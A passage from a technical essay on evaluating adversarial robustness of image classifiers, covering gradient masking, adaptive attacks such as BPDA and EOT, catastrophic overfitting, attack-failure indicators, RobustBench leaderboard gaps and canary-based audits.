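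In that case the evaluators had attacked the wrong model. Gradient masking causes similar gaps even when they attack the right one, because adversarial examples exist but following the gradient does not lead to them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no label, and proposes metrics for it.

### How gradients become useless

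*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defense's design can mask its gradients. One is to include a step without a usable derivative, which "shatters" the gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.68 all become 1111110000, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

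Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defense by keeping the encoding when computing the model's output but replacing its steps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), cut accuracy to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding. Using the ramps for the output as well made the attack many times less effective, because it then targeted a different model.

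Randomness in a defense can also make an attack fail. One defense resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only when the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

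Gradients can also shrink toward zero or grow extremely large when a defense runs many computations in sequence. PixelDefend adjusts an image pixel by pixel to make it look more like the training data. The cleaned image closely resembles the original, so an attacker can ignore the cleaning step when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues did this and lowered accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%, although PixelDefend's developers had considered a direct attack impractical.

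### Losing a gradient to rounding

An adversarially trained classifier usually contains none of these components, but its gradient can still vanish if its logits are large. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]$$

where p_i is the probability of class i and the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient with respect to the image is a sum of the logits' own gradients, weighted by these numbers. Here are the weights for the earlier example with logits of 5, 3 and 1, followed by the same logits multiplied by 10 and by 100, in standard 32-bit arithmetic:

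| Logits | Weight for the correct class | Weight for the runner-up | Weight for the third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | −0.133 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 500, 300, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the attack has no direction to follow. The problem in the middle row is easier to overlook. The correct class's probability has rounded to exactly 1, so its logit has zero weight in the gradient. The attack is still directed at raising the runner-up's logit, but no longer at lowering the correct class's. The gradient is also tiny, but that alone does no harm because PGD under an ℓ∞ limit uses only the gradient's signs.

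Dividing the logits by 100 before computing the loss turns 500, 300 and 100 back into 5, 3 and 1 and restores the weights in the first row. Any adversarial example that the attack now finds also fools the original model, because rescaling doesn't change its predictions. If the divisor is too large, the logits approach zero and the weights approach −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the attack pushes toward both wrong classes equally instead of concentrating on the closer one. It is therefore worth trying several divisors. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) includes a logit-scaling attack among its tests for this reason.

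### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training itself can also cause gradient masking, especially when developers save computation by training on single-step FGSM examples. After a certain point in training, accuracy under multi-step attacks may suddenly fall to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM stays high, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts it with ordinary robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

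A model can withstand a large step and fail at a smaller one. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 on the clean image. Along the direction that the gradient gives, the lead drops to −1 halfway to the limit and rises to 3 at the limit. FGSM moves straight to the limit, where the model classifies the image correctly. PGD with steps of ε/4 reaches the halfway point on its second step and finds an error. Training on FGSM examples does not correct that error, because those examples all lie at the limit.

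Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM and with their own single-step method, lp-FGSM. They used the same ε for training and testing, and averaged the results over three runs:

| ε (in 1/255) | FGSM, clean (%) | FGSM, AutoAttack (%) | lp-FGSM, clean (%) | lp-FGSM, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.86 | 61.58 | 85.71 | 62.12 |
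| 8 | 84.89 | 0.00 | 79.81 | 42.43 |
| 12 | 80.23 | 0.00 | 71.12 | 32.13 |

Clean accuracy does not indicate whether a model is robust. At 8/255, the FGSM network is five percentage points more accurate on clean images than the lp-FGSM network, yet it has no robustness. On ImageNet, FGSM training at 6/255 similarly gave 48.55% accuracy on clean images but only 0.08% under PGD.

Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to gradients that concentrate in a few input values. They measure this with a participation ratio, which estimates how many entries of a gradient g matter:

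$$\mathrm{PR}_1(g) = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

The ratio is 4 for a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1) and about 1.06 for (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). In the second case, FGSM still moves all four values by the full ε, so its step is 59 degrees away from the gradient. In their experiments, the ratio dropped sharply when the collapse began. Their method moves the less important values by less when the gradient is concentrated. This prevented the collapse in most of their tests, which supports the explanation, but with one setting the model still collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100.

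A model can avoid a collapse and still look too robust under PGD. Under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, lp-FGSM scored 51.31% at 8/255, nearly nine points above its 42.43% under AutoAttack. (The two figures come with different clean accuracies, 81.67% and 79.81%, so some of the gap may reflect differences between training runs.) A similar gap can reverse a ranking. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) reimplements more than twenty fast training methods in one codebase and tests them with several attacks. Mehouachi and Jabari reprint its results, including these for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

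| Training method | 50-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SSAT, a fast method | 51.46 | 38.33 |
| Standard training on PGD examples | 46.31 | 44.33 |

SSAT leads by five points under PGD but trails by six under AutoAttack. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on the attack used in training, because the model may have overfitted to it. These results suggest that the same caution applies to attacks similar to the training attack.

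A model's robustness can also depend on the random seed and on when training stops. Mehouachi and Jabari trained one FGSM-based recipe from three random seeds. In one run, accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37, while the other two runs never collapsed. The checkpoint saved at epoch 33 of the failed run still had 39.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Evaluators should therefore test the exact checkpoint developers release, since another run of the same recipe may behave very differently.

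### Four comparisons that can expose a failed attack

Once ε is large enough to turn every image the same gray, an attack is failing if accuracy stays above chance. Accuracy also should not rise as ε grows. However, zero accuracy at a large ε is little evidence that the accuracy measured at the standard ε is correct. Suppose the smallest adversarial perturbation for every image is 5/255, but the attack only succeeds when ε is at least twice that. Measured accuracy will be 100% at 8/255 and 0% at 10/255. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* treats zero accuracy at large ε as a sign that there is no gradient masking, but the test cannot establish that.

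Iterative attacks should do at least as well as FGSM. If FGSM causes more errors than PGD, PGD has probably become stuck. Poor settings can cause the same result even when the model's gradients are good, for example when the steps are too short to reach the edge of the permitted region. PGD causing more errors than FGSM is not evidence that the model is robust. A network with catastrophic overfitting passes this check because PGD reduces its accuracy to zero and FGSM does not.

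Gradient-free attacks usually do worse than gradient-based ones. Uesato and colleagues used one called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It adds a small random pattern v of +δ and −δ to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the image, and compares the two losses:

$$g = \frac{L(x+\delta v)-L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v, \qquad v_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

The attacker averages g over many patterns to estimate the gradient, then uses the estimate as in PGD. Because SPSA compares points a small distance apart, it can find a slope where the exact gradient is zero or misleading. A classifier with JPEG compression had 15% accuracy under a transfer attack and 0% under SPSA at 2/255.

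On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, SPSA left 51% accuracy and PGD left 47%. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. This 0.2% is more informative than the two accuracies, and Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image. If a gradient-based attack leaves 50% accuracy and a gradient-free one leaves 55%, those accuracies don't reveal a problem. But if the network classifies only 40% of images correctly under both attacks, the gradient-based attack missed errors on a tenth of the images.

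Carlini and colleagues note that existing gradient-free attacks do poorly on randomized models, and that those relying on confidence scores fail if the model hides or rounds its scores. An attack that needs only the predicted label can avoid the second problem, but it takes many more queries. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that its models are free of masking partly because AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, does little better than a gradient-based attack alone. This is useful evidence for deterministic models like these, but it would be weaker for a randomized one.

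Transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples built on another model, should also do worse than direct attacks. With thermometer encoding, however, transferred examples reduced accuracy to 67%, while the developers' direct attack reduced it only to 80%. The comparison depends on the source model. The examples that revealed this problem came from an adversarially trained network. Examples from an undefended copy barely affected the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, so an evaluator who transfers only from undefended models will seldom see evidence that a direct attack has failed.

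Athalye and colleagues listed versions of all these signs, along with a test using random points: 100,000 random perturbations within ε should not find errors that a gradient-based attack misses. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but many developers began to treat passing them as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights, in amounts set during training, and its developers had reported that it passed the whole checklist. Popovic and colleagues trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, with and without the noise, and attacked both versions with ten-step PGD:

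| Network | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | PGD with gradients averaged over 25 draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12 | 50.94 | no change, as the network is not random |
| With noise | 82.02 | 60.60 | 44.50 |

The noise appeared to add almost ten points of robust accuracy, and nothing on the checklist revealed a problem, but the better attack showed that the noise had lowered robust accuracy by more than six points.

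### Indicators of attack failure

Comparing final accuracies reveals little about why an attack failed. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, examine the attack's progress on each image instead. They define six failures, each with an automatic indicator and a suggested fix:

| Failure | What triggers the indicator | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
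| Noisy gradients | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by at least 10% on average | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Implementation error | The final image does not fool the model, but an earlier one did | Keep the best image found |
| No convergence | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Change the step size or add steps |
| Attack not adapted to the defense | The image fools a substitute model but not the defended one | Attack the complete defense |
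| Stuck in a flat region | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss function |

Evaluators check the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, because the run would be wasted if the gradients were unusable. They check the last indicator only if the attack still fails after the other fixes.

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries, including Foolbox and Torchattacks, mistakenly returned the last image even if an earlier one had been misclassified. When they repeated the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, PGD found an adversarial example for 23% of the images but then discarded it.

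They re-evaluated seven defenses on 100 images each and repaired the attacks according to the indicators. The table gives robust accuracy in percent:

| Defense | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
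| One detector from a larger defense | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 was enough to repair the attack on the ensemble. Defensive distillation had a saturated softmax, and computing the loss directly from the logits solved the problem. For k-winners-take-all, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 random points, corrected the code and added steps, but two indicators still suggested that a better attack was possible.

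No single loss function worked against every defense. DLR succeeded against defensive distillation, where cross-entropy failed completely, but did much worse than cross-entropy against deep neural rejection. That model often gives all classes nearly the same score, so the gap that DLR divides by is close to zero and the loss saturates.

The indicators did not trigger on two evaluations known to be sound, one of an undefended network and the other of an adversarially trained network. On six newer robust models, attacks with no limit on ε failed on between two and ten of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. That judgment seems too strong for most of the models. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within 8/255, and they did not present a better attack that lowered these models' accuracy. Their warning is more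 convincing for the model with 90% robust accuracy, on which all ten attempts failed.

According to Pintor and colleagues, AutoAttack's warnings about randomness and zero gradients took inspiration from the indicators.

### Planting adversarial examples

The indicators look for symptoms of failure. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly on a model that they know to be vulnerable. For each test image, they proceed as follows:

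1. Sample random altered images well inside the permitted region, and others exactly at distance ε.
2. Pass all of them through the defended network up to its last layer and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer to answer "inner" or "boundary" from these features. If it cannot separate the two groups perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original ones. Otherwise the test might add or remove a saturation problem.
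5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the clean image, which counts as "inner". Every sampled boundary image is a valid adversarial example, so a competent attack should find one.
6. Try about as many random perturbations as the attack made queries, to see how hard the task is.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. A high score means little if random guessing does almost as well. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. Adjusting the difficulty gives evaluators some freedom to help their own attack pass, so they should also publish the score from random guessing.

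The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defenses failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One of the original attacks scored only 0.04 on the test. Its code let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack, which kept changing the model. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to at most 1%.

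The other defense used a detector, which requires two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples get past the detector. In the inverted version, the detector flags the planted examples, and the attack must find examples that are flagged. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

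Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not reveal this flaw because the planted classifier gets every clean image right. In the other evaluation, random perturbations succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

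The errors that an attack finds are real even if the attack fails the test, but the accuracy it leaves may still be too high. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had greatly reduced the accuracy of the defenses. On one defense, accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, the scores of PGD and APGD fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0, so the strongest attack on this defense also scored highest on the test.

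### Why passing every check proves nothing

Each of these checks tests for a particular kind of failure, and an attack can fail in a way that none of them covers. The planted-example test shows that an attack can find planted examples in a model with a different last layer, but the original model's adversarial examples may be harder to find. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which can reveal known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

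A model can even pass every test and have no robustness. Take a well-trained robust classifier for CIFAR-10 and add one rule: if the lowest bits of an image's 3,072 color values match a secret pattern, give a wrong answer. Setting those bits changes each value by at most 1/255, so every image has an adversarial example within 1/255 and true robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero. But PGD follows the original classifier's gradients, so it measures that classifier's accuracy under attack. More steps or restarts don't change the result, a large ε still reduces accuracy to zero, and gradient-free and transfer attacks still do worse than PGD. A random perturbation matches the pattern with a probability of about 10⁻⁹²⁵. The planted-example test doesn't detect the rule either, because the new last layer bypasses it. Someone who read the model's code, however, would see the rule and could defeat the model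 by setting those bits in each image.

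## What a small set of attacks misses

The classifier with a hidden bit pattern is invented, but some published defenses also withstand a fixed list of attacks and fail against an attack designed for them. In April 2026, RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any recorded evaluation has found. The two figures are equal for 82 models, differ by at most 0.13 percentage points for another 11, and differ by 0.4 to 11.1 points for the remaining five. Equal figures may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

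### Claims that AutoAttack overturned

The Jacobian-regularized network is one of two models near the bottom of the leaderboard with almost no robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.26%. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) reported 67.2% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% after five steps of PGD, 27.6% after ten and 15.5% after twenty. Accuracy was still falling by nearly half each time the number of steps doubled, so it had not leveled off at 15.5%.

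The developers had also used transfer attacks to check for gradient masking. Their model kept 76.7% accuracy on adversarial examples made against an ordinary adversarially trained network, far more than under direct attack, and they took this as evidence against masking. However, its accuracy was 17.4% on examples made against independently trained copies of the defense, only two points more than under direct attack. The same comparison gave a gap of 14 points for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. A direct attack that barely beats a transferred one is probably missing many errors.

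The other model, ClusTR, came with a much larger claim. It groups the features of each class into clusters and labels an image by the clusters nearest to it. *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (2020) combined this with single-step adversarial training and reported 74.04% accuracy after 100 steps of PGD with ten restarts. The best competing method in the paper had 57.20%. AutoAttack left 0.00%. (RobustBench lists a larger architecture than the paper does, but the clean accuracy is 91.03% in both, so this is probably the same model.)

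ClusTR's developers had tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. The attack maximized the clustering loss from training instead of cross-entropy, and accuracy fell to 66.52%, a drop they considered marginal. They did not claim robustness beyond PGD attacks. The adaptive attack may also have been flawed, because the clustering loss is cut off at zero once an image is close enough to its own cluster and far enough from the others. On the most securely classified images, there may have been no gradient to follow.

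### Components added to a robust network

AutoAttack was less reliable for defenses that add a component to a network that is already robust. RobustBench lists the original networks too, so it is possible to see what each component contributed. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with the last row from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100:

| Added component | Original network, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known | Attack behind the lower figure |
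|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 | APGD examples transferred from the original network |
| MeanSparse | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, another network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 | APGD with BPDA |

Each component appears to add one to five points of robustness under AutoAttack, but leaves the model less robust than the original network under the tailored attack.

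MeanSparse replaces feature values close to a feature's average with the average itself. This removes small changes caused by an attacker, but it also makes the gradient zero wherever values are replaced. BPDA restores a usable gradient by treating MeanSparse as if it let those values through. The Stable Neural ODE passes the network's features through a differential equation, which should move them toward a stable point for their class so that small disturbances die out. Its attackers bypassed the equation by building adversarial examples on the original network, then fed them to the complete model.

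The original results gave some reason to doubt the defense. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that examples transferred from a plain network reduced accuracy from 55.59% to 34%, and mentions gradient masking as a possible reason. In another test, a CIFAR-100 network had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack without the differential equation. With the equation, accuracy was 4.33% at a running time of 6, 30.66% at 7 and 78.80% at 8. Running the equation longer may dampen perturbations, but it probably also shrinks the gradient passed back through it, and either effect would raise accuracy under a gradient-based attack.

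Disagreement between attacks is another sign that a small set may be missing errors. On an ordinary adversarially trained network in the same paper, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 53.70%, and all four AutoAttack attacks together reduced it to 53.69%. With the equation added, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 62.21%, and the four together reduced it to 57.76%. When each attack finds many errors that the others miss, a fifth attack would probably find more.

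RobustBench marks the AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable for the Stable Neural ODE but not for the MeanSparse models, so an evaluator can't rely on the automatic warnings alone. The top-ranked model also depends on whether the ranking uses AutoAttack accuracy or best known accuracy. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28% under AutoAttack. By best known accuracy, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, to which MeanSparse was added, ranks first at 73.71%.

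The largest of the five gaps, 11.1 points, is for k-winners-take-all and comes from the repeated runs of Square Attack described earlier. The smallest is for MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a more accurate ordinary one. Its developers' adaptive version of AutoAttack lowered the model's measured accuracy under attack from 70.08% to 69.71%.

### When the standard set is enough

Further attacks barely lower the accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks. The 11 models with gaps of at most 0.13 points are all of this type, and their lower figures come from adding another attack with multiple target classes to AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the leading network's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000, and a smaller network's from 38.83% to 38.77%. No recorded evaluation has brought the leading CIFAR-10 network's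 accuracy below 73.71%.

AutoAttack is therefore a good test for a deterministic network made of standard layers, whose robustness comes from the weights it learned in adversarial training. An evaluator should test further if the developers have added a component that rounds, sorts, clips, randomizes or repeatedly processes the signal, or if they have replaced the usual output layer or training loss. Even a model labeled "adversarially trained" may need this further testing, since ClusTR used adversarial training too.

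Some of this agreement may come from selection. RobustBench's admission rules exclude many of the defenses that AutoAttack handles badly, and developers who know which four attacks they will face can choose designs that do well against them. RobustBench welcomes adaptive evaluations as a complement to AutoAttack, partly to counter this selection.

### Building an attack for one defense

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences. The developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks, but often they had reused, unchanged, an attack that broke an earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen using only known techniques, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results.

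Their approach amounts to the following procedure:

1. Read the paper and the code, then run a simple gradient attack on the complete defense, including any preprocessing. Look at how the loss and the logits behave during the attack.
2. Find the component that blocks the attack. A complicated defense may depend on only one or two of its parts.
3. Remove that component, or replace it with something that has a useful gradient. If it is random, average the gradient over many draws.
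4. Choose a loss that rises as the defense gets closer to a wrong answer.
5. Add steps, restarts and target classes only after the basic attack works, and count successes on the original, unmodified defense.

One of the thirteen defenses shows why it helps to find the component that most affects the classifier's decision. It used three networks and added up four scores for each class. Attacks on the full sum had failed even with very large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues compared the scores and found that only one differed much between classes. PGD on that score alone, with more random samples than the defense used, cut the classifier's accuracy to below 5%.

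An attack can also fail because it averages the wrong quantity. Mixup inference blends each input with several random images and averages the model's predictions. Its developers ran several attacks that didn't account for the blending and averaged the resulting adversarial images, but a model may correctly classify an average of images that it misclassifies individually. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over many random blends at every step. This reduced accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same adversarially trained network achieved without blending.

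The choice of loss mattered most for a defense that gives each class a fixed target vector and labels an image by the nearest vector. The logits are negative distances, with the highest near 0 and the others near −200, so cross-entropy saturates. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the distances that decide the label, minimizing the squared distance to each wrong class's vector in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5%.

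Sometimes replacing the blocking component takes much more computation than a standard attack. On a k-winners-take-all network, the loss stays flat for a tiny distance and then jumps, so the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the gradient by averaging over 20,000 nearby points at each of 100 steps, which took about two million evaluations per image. Their attack reduced an adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

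Tramèr and colleagues found that several defenses combining adversarial training with another component were less robust than the same network with adversarial training alone. The likely reason is that a component that blocks the evaluator's attack also blocks the attack used in training, so the model trains on weak examples and never learns to resist strong ones.

### Error-correcting codes, step by step

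One of the thirteen defenses uses an idea from data transmission. It assigns each class a codeword of zeros and ones and trains a separate classifier for each position. Suppose the codeword for "cat" is 1100 and the codeword for "dog" is 0011. If the four classifiers output 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the closest codeword is 1100, so the answer is "cat". An attacker who fools only one classifier usually won't change the answer.

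The developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. True robust accuracy cannot exceed 10% at ε = 0.5, so the second figure must overstate the defense's robustness. The developers, however, argued that the defense could not be masking its gradients because accuracy fell as ε grew.

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each classifier's raw output z passed through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

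$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dz} = s(1-s)$$

The code then took a logarithm, applied a softmax to get class probabilities, and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. The sigmoid alone can reduce the computed gradient to zero. If z is 20, s is 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed derivative, s(1 − s), is then 1 × 0 = 0, and the attack gets no gradient information from that classifier.

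The repair was to remove the sigmoid and the first logarithm during the attack and to replace cross-entropy with the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner. Some ordinary improvements then removed most of the remaining accuracy:

| Attack at ε = 0.031 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 57% |
| Sigmoid and logarithm removed, margin loss | below 20% |
| Also targeting nine wrong classes from five random starts each, and keeping any success | below 5% |

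Most of the drop came from removing two functions that an attacker has no need for.

### Many attacks of one type

A long list of attacks may still be a narrow test if the attacks are similar. The original evaluation of an ensemble trained for diversity used PGD and two close relatives, each with ten steps of ε/10. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such similar attacks tend to fail together. At ε = 0.01, tripling PGD's step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and three repetitions reduced it to 7%. An attack invented after the original evaluation was published, which follows the decision boundary, made the ensemble misclassify all the remaining images.

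Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can replace attacks designed by hand. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it, such as the classifier with the hidden bit pattern. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and it only partly succeeded on two that their own attacks broke completely. The argument also applies to attacks designed by hand, so a failed adaptive attack is better evidence of robustness than a failed standard one, but it still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

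### Changes outside the trained norm

Even a perfect attack within the ℓ∞ limit would not test other types of change. The ordinary network in the Stable Neural ODE experiments, which was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, had 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 59.42% at 0.5 in ℓ2. The ℓ2 figure is below the 66.09% to 72.91% that Croce and Hein measured at the same limit on five networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, and below the 76.36% average that Bunzel reports for the 20 models on the current ℓ2 leaderboard. The architectures and training data differ, so the training norm explains only part of this gap.

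An evaluator also can't tell from two separate scores how many images survive both types of attack. This network classifies 85.48% of images correctly when they are clean, 53.69% under the ℓ∞ attack and 59.42% under the ℓ2 attack. The share that survives both could be as high as 53.69%, if every image that survives the ℓ∞ attack also survives the ℓ2 attack, or as low as 53.69 + 59.42 − 85.48 = 27.63%, if the two attacks succeed on as few of the same images as possible. The true figure is probably near the top of this range, because images close to a decision boundary tend to be misclassified under any attack. An evaluator can find it by counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack in both norms.

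Sparse changes, which alter a few pixels by any amount, need their own attacks. One of the thirteen defenses tries to remove them by keeping only each image's strongest frequency components. Its developers claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker may alter 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues doubted this because earlier research had shown that altering 25 pixels can change what a person sees. They found that this compression step had a usable gradient, so they attacked it and the classifier together. Half the images were misclassified with 14.8 or fewer altered pixels, compared with about 15 for a network with no defense.

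Small movements of an image fall outside the usual perturbation limits. In a 32×32 image with a vertical edge between black and white running from top to bottom, moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 96 color values by the full range. This change is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and almost 20 times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, yet a viewer would hardly notice it. A score at 8/255 is therefore almost no evidence of robustness to shifts and rotations.

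Shifts and rotations are among the easiest changes to test. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions, and rotations from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of two give 31 angles. Together they make 1,519 versions of an image, fewer than the 5,000 queries in one run of Square Attack. An evaluator can try them all and get the exact accuracy over that grid, though not for the angles in between.

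Other distortions, such as blur, artificial fog or warping, are harder to cover because nobody can list them all in advance. If developers train on the same distortions that the evaluator uses, the test no longer measures how the model handles an unforeseen attack. The evaluator should keep some types out of training and set a separate strength limit for each. The evaluator should also report results for each type separately, because an average could hide one that fools the model on every image.

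### Weak inputs behind an average score

A single robust accuracy figure also hides differences between images. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) look for the weakest cases by planting examples in the training data. They borrow the idea from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, and check whether a trained model reveals them.

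To choose the canaries, they train a reference model on the unaltered data. For each training image, m is the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and the selection score estimates how much of that lead would remain after an attack:

$$s = m - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla m\|_1$$

In the earlier two-input classifier, the lead was 0.35 and the gradient entries were 3 and −2, whose absolute values sum to 5. With ε at 0.10, the score is 0.35 − 0.10 × 5 = −0.15, so the formula predicts that an attack will succeed. Jung and Szyller select the images with the lowest scores, change each label to the runner-up class and train a new model. They keep only the canaries whose false label this model has learned. Then they run 20 steps of PGD to find a perturbation that restores the original label.

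On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images as canaries, they tested standard adversarial training and two variants, MART and TRADES. MART puts more weight on images that the model gets wrong, and TRADES balances clean accuracy against robustness. All attacks used ε = 8/255, and the attack success rate covers only test images that the model first classified correctly:

| Training | Robust accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Canaries learned (%) | Learned canaries restored (%) |
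|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 51.31 | 36.82 | 67.40 | 91.10 |
| MART | 52.72 | 35.49 | 80.60 | 88.59 |
| TRADES | 49.79 | 38.65 | 98.00 | 64.29 |

The three models are within three points of each other in robust accuracy but 27 points apart on the canaries. With standard adversarial training, PGD restored 61.13% of the learned canaries at only 4/255. Jung and Szyller also made the canaries easier to restore by moving each one toward the decision boundary and retraining. Under TRADES, two rounds of this raised the share restored from 64.29% to 73.81%, although the model learned fewer of the false labels.

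The audit found weak guarantees but no false ones for certified defenses. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guaranteed ℓ2 radius from the votes. The average radius was 0.449 for regular images and 0.061 for canaries. No attack restored a canary's label within its guaranteed radius.

The high success rates on canaries are hard to compare with ordinary attack success rates, because an ordinary attack moves an image away from its correct class, while the audit moves a mislabeled image back toward it. Similar training images with correct labels probably surround each canary, so the region with the false label may be small. Jung and Szyller's comparison supports this. When they chose both the images and the false labels at random under TRADES, PGD still restored 52.27% of the learned canaries, compared with an ordinary success rate of 38.78%. So roughly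 half of the gap between the canary and ordinary success rates appears even without selecting weak images, though this estimate rests on only 88 learned canaries.

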